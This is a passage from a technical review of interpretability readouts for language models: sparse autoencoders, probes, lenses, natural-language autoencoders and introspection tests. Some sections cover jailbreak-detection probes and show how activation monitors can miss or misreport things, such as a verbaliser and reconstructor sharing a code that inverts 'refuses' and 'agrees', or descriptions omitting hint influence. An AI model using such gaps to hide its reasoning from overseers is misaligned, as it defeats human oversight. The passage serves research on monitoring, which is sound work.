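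At one million features, the same method still left many of them dead. The fall from 87% to below 1% also required a different optimiser, SparseAdam. Ordinary Adam keeps a running average of past updates for each feature. When a feature is inactive, this average becomes outdated and can push the feature in a bad direction. SparseAdam updates the average only when the feature is active.

Low rank can't be the whole cause of dead features. The residual stream's effective rank is similarly high in all three layers, but with 32 active features, 27.0% of all features were dead in layer 15 and only 0.13% in layer 23. Doubling the number of active features cut the layer-15 figure to 1.7% without changing the activations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation and that the mechanism is unresolved.

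Reviving dead features also recovers little of the missing variance. When the number of dead features fell from 16,144 to 4, the normalised error fell only from 0.334 to 0.317. Allowing 80 active features instead of 50, without the special starting directions, reduced the error to 0.278, even though more than 6,000 features remained dead. For these attention outputs, the limit on active features therefore contributed more to the error than the loss of nearly half the dictionary.

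### One number, ten features

The number of active features can also overstate how many separate things a model represents. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break.

They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for features that responded to the character count. Of the 10 million features in their dictionary, ten responded to different, overlapping parts of the range. For example, one was active at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65. At most counts, two or three were active together, and their strengths rose and fell as the line grew longer.

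Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. The curve is one-dimensional because only the count varies along it, but it lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary uses ten features to represent it.

The model uses this curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected the loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's component in that subspace with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

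A curve helps the model tell 150 neighbouring values apart. A straight line would need either very large activations at the far end or very small gaps between values. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring values apart while all the activations have similar lengths. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, so its good fit didn't reveal the curve.

A sparse dictionary splits such a curve among many features because using more features reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose a quantity moves around a circle and ten features point to places on it 36 degrees apart. If only one feature can be active, the worst-placed point is 18 degrees from the nearest direction, and the reconstruction misses 9.5% of that point's squared length. With 20 features, the worst error is 2.4%. If two neighbouring features can be active together, they can reconstruct any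 point between them exactly. Some error remains on a curve that twists out of the plane, and the reconstruction from the ten character-count features had slight kinks near each feature's direction.

More features give a finer approximation, so a larger dictionary may divide a quantity further without discovering anything new. Gurnee and colleagues found similar counting features in dictionaries of different sizes, but some split according to the line width of the text. They call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the interpretation. Curvature might also explain some of the non-linear error that Engels and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. That error stays constant as the dictionary grows, while adding features along a simple curve should reduce the error, as the circle shows.

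### Dictionary probes and plain probes

If a dictionary separates an activation into meaningful concepts, a probe that reads a few of its features might need fewer labels or work better on unfamiliar text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 binary classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared this probe with five methods that use the activation directly, including an ordinary linear probe.

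Trying more methods raises the chance that one will do best by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured only that method on the test data. Adding dictionary probes to the available methods slightly reduced average performance when labels were plentiful and made no meaningful difference when labels were few or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on training data with wrong labels, dictionary probes did no better than plain ones.

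Dictionary probes often did worse on text that differed from the training data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations (0.5 is chance). Kantamneni and colleagues found that the feature did not respond to the French phrase, so its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

Their experiments also show that a weak comparison can make a dictionary look useful. Dictionary probes that read only the last token beat the plain methods on 2.2% of tasks. When the probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, they beat plain methods that still read one token on 19.6% of tasks. When the plain methods also combined information from the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

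In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on some datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. A plain linear probe was almost perfect on the new material, scoring above 0.999. The best single dictionary feature could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did worse than the plain probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

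In another test, which bears more directly on what a dictionary captures, they trained an ordinary linear probe on the full reconstruction instead of the original activation. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar data. On the new data it fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the dictionary further trained on chat. The reconstruction had therefore lost some information that helped the probe generalise, which a test on familiar data alone would have missed.

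Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that sparse probing is a poor test of whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not help, because a classifier that uses a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses the whole activation. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from the probes with 20 features, and Smith and colleagues had raised a similar doubt themselves. It doesn't apply to the test on full reconstructions, where the probe could use everything the dictionary kept. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a large gap still suggests the dictionary failed to find the right concepts, and that the team was also pessimistic because of failures in other tasks.

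Both sides saw more promise in using dictionaries to discover things without labels. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so they corrected the data, which probably helped the plain probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that exposed wrong labels in a widely used grammar dataset, although an ordinary probe could find many of the same errors.

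Marks argues that dictionaries could be most useful when people know that a classifier relies on the wrong cue but have no labelled data to isolate it. He and his colleagues used a dictionary to pick out gender-related features by hand and remove gender information from a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words later proved effective too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

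## How much information gets through, in bits or compared with a probe?

How many bits get through a readout depends on noise as well as on dimensions. In the running example, one direction has a variance of 1,000 and the other 999 each have a variance of 1. Together they can carry about 504 bits if the noise variance in each direction is 1, but only about 9 if it is 100. The effective dimensionality is the same in both cases. The noise level of a real readout is usually unknown, so researchers often compare one readout with another. In one comparison, a linear probe could usually detect whether someone had altered a model's activations, while the model's own answers were no better than chance.

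### Why bits need a noise floor

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A reading that always identifies which of eight equally likely topics a text is about provides three bits. Channel capacity is the most mutual information a channel can deliver per use, given limits on its inputs such as their total variance.

Without noise, a vector of real numbers has no finite capacity, because even one real number can have endlessly many digits. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in several common types of deterministic network, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If the inputs come from a finite list, the mutual information is a constant that does not depend on the network's weights.

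If 10,000 equally likely texts all produce different activations, those activations carry log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits about which text the model read. The same holds at every layer where the activations differ, and a single coordinate recorded to enough digits could carry as much. The figure therefore measures the size of the text sample, not any property of the model.

Rounding the activations is one way to get a more useful number, but the result depends on how finely one rounds, as *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) points out. If a coordinate is spread evenly between −1 and 1, bins of width 0.5 give 2 bits, and bins of width 0.01 give 7.6 bits.

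*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) trained networks with Gaussian noise added to every hidden layer, which makes the information each layer carries about the input finite and well defined. Small image classifiers trained with a little noise learned representations similar to those of classifiers trained without it. Language models usually run without such noise, so a researcher applying this method to them has to choose a noise level that reflects some real limit.

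Numerical precision is one such limit. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers near 100 in steps of 0.5, so smaller differences are lost. Interference between features usually matters more. Suppose 50 features are active, with an average squared strength of 1 and random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. A linear readout of one feature then picks up noise from the other 49, with a variance of about 49/4,096, or 0.012. The reader can also be the limit, for example if a probe is trained on too few labels to learn its direction accurately or a person looks at only the top 25 words.

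### From a spectrum to bits

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution and every direction has independent Gaussian noise of variance N, the information that gets through is

bits = ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢ/N),

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Activations with the same spectrum but a different distribution can't carry more than this, so the formula gives an upper limit for real ones. For the interference example, it gives at most about 3 bits about the strength of one feature.

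The table applies the formula to the running example.

| Noise variance | Bits from the largest direction | Bits from the other 999 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 3,326 | 3,334 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 499.5 | 504 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 68.7 | 72 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 9 |

The largest direction holds half of the variance but provides only 1% of the bits when the noise variance is 1. Each additional bit from one direction requires about four times as much variance, so many weak directions can together carry far more information than one strong direction. They lose this advantage once the noise variance is much larger than theirs.

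The participation ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much information the activations carry. It is 4.0 in the running example, and would also be 4 if the same total variance were spread equally over just four directions. But at a noise variance of 1, the activations would then carry 18 bits, compared with 504 in the running example. At a noise variance of 100, the gap would be smaller, with 5 bits compared with 9.

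The formula gives the number of bits a particular spectrum carries, which can be less than the channel's capacity. If the same total variance were spread evenly over all 1,000 directions, the activations would carry 792 bits at a noise variance of 1, which is the capacity for that total variance and noise.

### From a sparse list to bits

If a sparse readout lists k active features out of n, there are C(n, k) possible lists, and naming one takes at most log₂ C(n, k) bits. This is about 586 bits for 50 active features out of 65,536, and about 332 bits for 25 words (the Jacobian lens's typical occupancy) out of a vocabulary of 100,000.

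These figures cover only which items are on the list. If a reader could also distinguish 16 levels of strength for each of the 50 features, the strengths would add at most 200 bits.

The count is a maximum that assumes every combination is equally likely. Real features tend to occur together, so once a reader knows that one is active, the features that usually accompany it add little information. If the 65,536 features came in groups of about ten that always activated together, fifty active features would amount to five groups out of about 6,554, and the maximum would fall from 586 bits to 56. Likewise, a list of 25 words would carry about 32 bits instead of 332 if it came from two concepts, each of which always produced the same related words. The earlier "shark" example suggests that the Jacobian lens's lists contain a good deal of this repetition.

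We also can't tell from the count what the information is about. Even a dictionary of random directions can produce a list of 50 features for every activation. That list might narrow down which activation it came from without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

### Why a summary can be easier to read than the original

Under the data-processing inequality, processing can't add information about the original. If a property Y affects a reading Z only through an activation h, then

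I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h),

where I is mutual information. By the same rule, giving a reader more activations can't reduce the information available about Y.

The inequality applies to the best possible reader, but a real reader has limited training and computing power. Extra input can make such a reader worse, as in the earlier study where probes on ten dimensions were more accurate than probes on the full activation. Processing can also help by turning information into a form the reader can use.

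In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave it either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random places in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all 32 phrasings of the question.

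The descriptions depend on the text only through the activations, so they can't contain more information about the author than the text does. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was much more accurate when it read the text alone. The text therefore contained information that Qwen3-8B could not use when asked directly.

### Describing activations in words

The descriptions came from a natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. A verbaliser describes an activation in ordinary text, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on three Claude models and found that the descriptions were informative but also contained false claims about the text, which further training did not make less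 frequent.

In theory, a description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 1,660 bits, nearly three times the maximum for the list of 50 features. The real figure must be much lower because English is so predictable, and some of those bits may mislead the reader.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out descriptions that mislead a human reader. For example, the verbaliser could always write "refuses" when the model agrees and "agrees" when it refuses, and the reconstructor could learn the same code. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but a person reading the description would be told the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which one autoencoder started training on implausible descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance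 by the end, and a standard autoencoder explained 70%. A judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

The reconstruction score can also miss differences in information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) argues that two descriptions can earn the same score even if they fit different sets of activations. For example, one description might fit activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another those at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess is (0, 0) in both cases, with the same average error. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, its descriptions were as useful as those from ordinary training, and unsupported details increased less.

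Bazzani and Mossing's results fit this criticism. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period and the methods the model used for math problems, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Descriptions compared with the transcript

To measure what a reader can learn from the descriptions, Denamganaï wrote multiple-choice tests about conversations from WildChat, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B processed the transcripts, and each model's autoencoder described the resulting activations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true statement, then produced up to eight false versions by changing one or two of its claims. Another language model, acting as judge, had to pick the true statement using either the transcript or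 the autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the transcript.

The judge might be able to spot the false statements from their wording alone, so Denamganaï also measured its score with evidence from an unrelated conversation. The gain is how much of the gap between that baseline score and a perfect score the judge closes when it gets evidence from the right conversation. With the description, the gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% with the transcript.

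The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from. The judge reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857 (chance is 0.5) when the false statements were about other conversations. The descriptions therefore captured the general subject but few of the details that separate a true statement from a similar false one.

The size of the gap partly results from the design. The transcript settles every statement in this test, so by the data-processing inequality no description can contain more of the relevant information than the transcript does. The filtering also removed false statements that a judge reading the transcript would have accepted. Some details may also have been missing from the activation, which came from a single token position. A linear probe on the same activations gained only 17%, which fell to 5%, indistinguishable from zero, when the true statement was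 reworded.

### When the transcript is not enough

A reader can learn more from activations than from the transcript if the question depends on the model's weights, such as whether the model acquired a certain tendency in training. Someone who knew the weights and had unlimited computing power would learn nothing extra, because they could work out every activation from the transcript.

Denamganaï tested one case of this kind by having Qwen and Gemma answer multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion favoring one option. In some trials the hint changed the model's answer, and in others it pointed to the option the model had chosen without it. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so only the run without the hint shows whether the hint made a difference.

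Linear probes on the activation just before the answer separated the two cases with scores of 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma. Hints that changed the answer always pointed to wrong options, so the probes could have succeeded partly by recognising wrong answers. But for Qwen, the probe scored 0.84 on general-knowledge questions where the hint pointed to a wrong option in both cases, although the sample was small and the confidence interval was 0.67–0.96.

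Almost none of this information reached the descriptions. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them had a gain above 8%. Replacing the descriptions with the logit lens's top 30 tokens did not help. The test covered only one token position, which Denamganaï chose because the probe worked best there, so descriptions from other positions might mention the hint.

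Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their improvements to the autoencoder did not raise its score on that test, and they suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. However, Denamganaï's probes detected such information in two other models, so the descriptions may be leaving it out.

### A model's own report compared with a probe

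The easiest way to get a readout is to ask the model. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models can report changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation while it processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. In matched sham trials, the model got the same question without the alteration. None of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could reliably distinguish the altered trials from the sham trials.

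The comparison with a probe covers two of these models:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the model's yes-or-no report (0.5 is chance) | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Probe's correct answers on new activations | 46 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Information in the probe's answer, out of 1 bit | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Information in the model's report | Less than 0.0001 bits | Less than 0.0001 bits |

The bit figures follow from the published scores if the probes' errors are equally common in both directions. A probe with error rate e then provides 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. A probe with 75% accuracy provides only about a fifth of a bit, even though its accuracy is halfway between chance and perfect.

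Ferrara defines an extraction ratio, which divides the report's margin over chance by the probe's. For Qwen, this is about 0.0005/0.458, or 0.1%, and for Mistral it is 0.0011/0.250, or 0.4%. The idea comes from psychology. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar measure called the M-ratio, which compares how well people do a task with how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

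These two ratios are indistinguishable from zero. Counting unreadable reports as evidence of no change, instead of leaving them out, made the overall margin negative. The ratio would be far smaller in bits, because for small margins the information shrinks with the square of the margin.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 144 labelled activations, while the models had no training for the task. When Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen on 800 examples and tested it with alterations it had not seen in training, Qwen correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials. A verbal report can therefore carry the full bit, at least for the kind of change used in training. The near-zero ratio describes how models use the channel without such training, not the channel's capacity.

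Even without training, Qwen's answers contained some information about whether a trial had been altered. It always answered that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 in altered trials and 0.86 in sham trials. Confidence alone separated the two with a score of 0.647.

### Reporting which concept was added

Models may be better at identifying a change to their activations when it represents a recognisable concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added the direction for one of nine concepts, such as "death" or "programming", to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation. They then removed it and asked the model which concept they had added.

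Perfect answers would provide log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. With a simple prompt, the answers provided 0.61 bits. Adding a document that explained how a model could detect such a change raised this to 1.05 bits. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, although the model never identified "cats" or "bread". The 1.66 figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of the 24 prompts.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read these answers with the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, and the signal weakened in the last layers, so the answers differ somewhat from what a user would see. Mutual information also counts consistent mistakes as information. If a model always answered "love" when the concept was "fear" and "fear" when it was "love", its answers would carry as much information as correct ones, as with the autoencoder's private code.

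### Which directions a model can report

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared reports about different directions in the same activations. They used short first-person sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over the tokens and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labelled the sentence 1 if this value was above the median and 0 if it was below. After seeing a series of labelled sentences, the model had to predict the label of a new one.

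The model did best when the direction came from a classifier trained to separate moral from immoral behaviour. It did less well with the principal components that had the most variance, and worst with later components. More examples improved its predictions, but it still did much worse than an ideal observer, a linear classifier with access to the activations. Each label contains one bit, so the differences show how much of that bit the model could report.

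The Gaussian formula would predict the advantage of high-variance components if the model read all directions with similar noise. But variance can't be the whole explanation, since the moral direction gave better results than even the strongest components.

Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report on a space with far fewer dimensions than their activations have. But the model also saw every sentence, so it could have learned the rule from the text without reading its own activations. A label that roughly means "immoral" is easy to guess from the text, but the label for a late principal component may not correspond to anything words can describe. Giving the same labelled sentences to a different model would show how much of the result depends on access to the activations.

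## Does a wider or higher-rank representation give a more reliable reading?

Width is a poor guide to how reliable a reading will be. The same kind of probe works on one Pythia model with 2,048 dimensions and nearly fails on another of the same width, and two lenses can produce different words from the same activation. There is much less evidence on effective rank, because researchers have rarely compared it directly with probe accuracy.

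### What reliability means

A reading can be reliable in four ways. It can be accurate on new data, stay the same when the tool is refitted, or match what another tool gives, and the tool can work equally well on other models. A readout may do well on one of these and badly on the rest. For example, a probe that has learned the wrong cue may still give almost the same scores each time it is retrained.

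Wider models may be easier to read because, in theory, the same number of active features interfere with each other less. In the previous section's example with 50 active features, the variance of the interference falls from 0.064 at a width of 768 to 0.010 at a width of 5,120. But this advantage disappears if wider models keep more features active at once, and a probe on a wider model has to learn more weights from the same labels.

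A more basic limitation of effective rank is that a spectrum contains no information about labels. Suppose activations have variance 1 along some direction, and a yes-or-no property shifts their average to 0.9 or −0.9. The remaining variance is 0.19, and if it is Gaussian, a probe is right 98% of the time. If the property shifts the average to only 0.1 or −0.1, the remaining variance is 0.99 and the probe is right 54% of the time. The total variance is 1 in both cases, so the spectrum, effective rank and participation ratio are identical. Rank could still predict accuracy in practice, but only if models with a higher rank also tend to separate the classes better.

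### Probing for unexpected errors

The most direct evidence on width comes from Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, who tested whether a linear probe can tell when a model is about to predict badly. The measurement works as follows:

1. Run the model on Wikipedia text. At each token, record the loss, the highest probability the model gave to any token (its confidence), and the length of the activation.
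2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the loss from the confidence and the length.
3. Label each token by whether its loss was higher than the formula predicted.
4. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the activation.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing what confidence and length explain in both.

The controls matter because a model's loss is usually high when its confidence is low, and anyone can read the confidence from the output without a probe. In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation was 0.514 without controls and 0.289 with them. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 0.650 to 0.240, so Qwen looks easier to read than GPT-2 only when the controls are left out. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation.

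Even 0.289 may be too high. When Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the model's output probabilities, the correlation fell to 0.211 in GPT-2 and 0.103 in Qwen. Part of the probe's signal therefore comes from the overall shape of the output distribution.

### Two models of the same width

The Pythia models are useful for testing width because they all have the same training data and similar training procedures. The table gives the correlation after controlling for confidence and length.

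| Model | Width | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

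The signal is close to zero in the two models with 24 layers and 16 heads, although one is twice as wide as the other. A second version of the 1.4B model, trained on deduplicated text, scored 0.100. The 1B model has the same width as the 1.4B models but more than twice the correlation. Across the eight models in the table, the rank correlation between width and signal is about −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample.

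The same holds in other model families. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, but their correlations are 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael tried a non-linear probe with tuned settings on three weak models, and it did not recover the signal.

These results are better evidence against width than for the paper's explanation that the configuration of layers and heads decides whether training preserves the signal. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell from the data which of the two matters. The signal also fluctuates during training. In the 1.4B model it was 0.314 after 1,000 steps, 0.113 after 32,000, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. In the 1B model it dipped to 0.134 after 16,000 steps and then recovered. Both models would have counted as failures at step 16,000, and neither would have at step 64,000. Width stayed at 2,048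 throughout, so it can't explain these changes.

### Probes that agree on a weak signal

A probe can be highly repeatable and still recover very little. Carmichael trained several probes on the same activations from different random starting points and compared their scores. In Llama 3.2 3B, the scores agreed almost perfectly (0.998), but the signal was only 0.091. Gemma 3 1B had lower agreement (0.784) and a higher signal (0.216).

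Too little data can also produce repeatable but misleading results. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has a width of 896, the correlation stayed near 0.15 when the probe had 150 to 450 training tokens per dimension, and it varied little between random starts. The correlation rose to 0.215 at 600 tokens per dimension, or about 540,000 in total, and to 0.248 at 1,000 per dimension. Comparing models of different widths with the same number of labels could therefore make the wider ones look worse than they are.

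Accuracy on new text also varied widely, even within one model. Probes trained on Wikipedia kept 45–75% of their signal on C4, a large collection of web pages. In GPT-2, the correlation was 0.539 on Python code and 0.086 on another web collection. Training probes directly on C4 usually failed. Carmichael attributes this to noisier labels, but has no way to predict which models will succeed.

Giving the probe more inputs did not help either. A probe on a sparse dictionary with 24,576 features, 32 times GPT-2's width, scored 0.255, while a probe on the activation itself scored 0.288. One possible reason is that dictionaries learn to reconstruct high-variance directions, and the ten strongest principal components account for only 3.7% of the probe's direction. They would account for about 1.3% of a random direction in 768 dimensions, so the probe's direction is not unusually far from them. The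 3.7% figure mainly shows that a measure dominated by a few large eigenvalues would carry little information about this signal.

### Direct tests of rank

A direct test would measure the effective rank or participation ratio of activations in many models and correlate it with probe accuracy on the same text and layers. Such tests appear to be very rare. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) measures both probe accuracy and a form of rank, but it measures the rank of attention weight matrices, which need not match the rank of the residual stream.

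Four models appear both in Carmichael's study and in the effective-rank measurements by Wang and colleagues described earlier, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Effective rank of residual stream | Share of width | Correlation after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 656 | 85% | 0.288 |
| Pythia-160M | 662 | 86% | 0.382 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,327 | 91% | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,611 | 88% | 0.093 |

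The two models with the highest effective ranks have the weakest signals. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the two studies used different texts and often different layers. But the Llama result shows that activations can spread over nearly 90% of the available dimensions while a linear probe recovers almost nothing about unexpected errors.

Probes for grammaticality, by contrast, work better in larger models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on 67 datasets. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets in Pythia-14m and 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, and parameter count was the best predictor of success across 25 models. Larger models are usually wider, but they also have more layers and model language better, so this doesn't isolate the effect of width. The two results are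 compatible because grammaticality is a property of the text, which a more capable model can represent better, whereas unexpected errors depend on a model's own predictions and are different in a more capable model.

Accuracy also depends on where in a layer the probe reads. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), probes on the output of a layer's second normalisation step beat probes on the residual stream at the end of the layer, even though both vectors have the same width. This result held across layers. Choosing the layer and the module together gave the best results, and intermediate layers beat the final one.

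### Loudness as a predictor

If width and rank do not show where a probe will work, a measure tied to one property might. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, propose one called J-lens loudness, which needs no labels. For a list V of words related to the property,

loudness = ln Σ lens(h)ᵥ, summed over the tokens v in V,

where lens(h)ᵥ is the probability that the Jacobian lens gives to token v. If the lens gives "left" 20%, "right" 10% and every other word on the list nothing, the loudness is ln 0.3, or −1.2.

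They tested it on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had to move through grid mazes one step at a time and wrote out their reasoning before each move. The property was the direction of movement. Dimofte and colleagues chose where to probe as follows:

1. Start with a few direction words and add tokens with similar spellings or meanings, such as the Spanish "derecho". After removing some false matches by hand, they had 446 tokens for GPT-OSS and 643 for Qwen.
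2. Compute the loudness at each layer and position, and choose the layer with the highest average.
3. At that layer, keep the loudest positions in each chain of reasoning, 20 for GPT-OSS and 60 for Qwen.

They used labels only to train and test the probes. For each label, they cut off the model's reasoning at a given token and made the model answer immediately with up, down, left or right. The probe then had to predict this answer from the activation at that token.

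The table shows the accuracy of linear probes trained on random positions, which gives loud positions no advantage in training. Chance is 25%.

| Positions tested | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Loudest by J-lens | 75.1% | 43.2% |
| Loudest by logit lens | 69.8% | 42.1% |
| Random | 65.5% | 34.7% |

In a separate comparison with one position per sentence, the same kind of probe scored 57.0% at the loudest position and 51.8% at the final punctuation mark, where earlier work found that models summarise information.

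Dimofte and colleagues tested whether a model's answer is easy to predict at loud positions only because the model is about to state a direction. They used a second label that comes from the maze itself, whether the goal lies to the left or right. In GPT-OSS, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 60% in the quietest tenth of positions to 91% in the loudest, where chance is 50%. These probes were trained on loud positions, which favours the loudest tenth. The trend persisted when they removed every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it. Loudness for words about the maze's layout, such as "wall", did not predict accuracy on directions, so loudness does not just mark positions that are generally informative.

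Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS, choosing by loudness gave layer 15, where probes scored 80.0% on loud positions, compared with 81.8% at the best layer, 17. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the middle layer would have worked about as well. In Qwen, the loudest layer was at or near the top.

The lens itself could not read the direction. Its top-ranked direction word was right only 27% of the time in GPT-OSS and 33% in Qwen. Two tools can therefore give almost completely different readings of an activation even when the first predicts where the second will be accurate.

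This evidence covers one property in one kind of task. A second test was inconclusive because the probes could barely read the contents of maze squares anywhere. Dimofte and colleagues fitted their lenses to the models' own maze runs, so a lens fitted to ordinary text might select different positions.

### The same activation in two languages

The text used to fit a lens can greatly affect its reading. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese equivalent, 伦敦.

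They repeated this for 80 prompts at four layers in each of two models, and counted how often the top tokens differed:

| Lenses compared | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|
| English and Chinese, Ministral-3-8B | 64–100%, depending on the layer |
| Two English or two Chinese fits, Ministral-3-8B | 1–10% |
| English and Chinese, Qwen3.5-9B | 51–80% |
| English Jacobian lens and English regression lens, Qwen3.5-9B | 49–92% |

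Both lenses in each pair read the same activations, so neither the width nor the rank of those activations can explain why the lenses disagree. Fitting on 300 texts instead of 100 barely changed the Qwen figures, which suggests that the lenses differ systematically and not just because of noise. A researcher who refitted a lens only on more English text would find it very stable and could miss the problem.

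On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the readout was mostly in Latin script with the English lens and mostly in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. This weakens a common inference, made by Gurnee and colleagues, that English words in the readout of a Chinese prompt are a sign that the model is working in English.

The two readings may still have something in common. To look for shared features, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding, which breaks each token's row into a combination of these features plus a remainder. Multiplying each part by the vector that the lens passes to the unembedding gives its contribution to the token's score. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. Features contributed 20.43 points to this difference, and the remainder contributed −0.06.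 The largest contributions came from features related to software defects.

In the London example, one feature contributed most to both words. A comment posted with the first version of *Sparse Readout Prism* reported a shared dominant feature on 77 of 80 prompts. The revised paper drops this figure and reports weaker agreement. Depending on the layer, English and Chinese lenses shared a dominant feature on 26–75% of prompts in Qwen and 44–78% in Ministral. These figures include prompts where both lenses gave the same token, which makes a match much easier. Where the tokens differed, the lenses shared a dominant feature 44% of the time in Qwen and 60–61% in Ministral. Features are therefore more stable than words, but they also depend on the text used to fit the lens.

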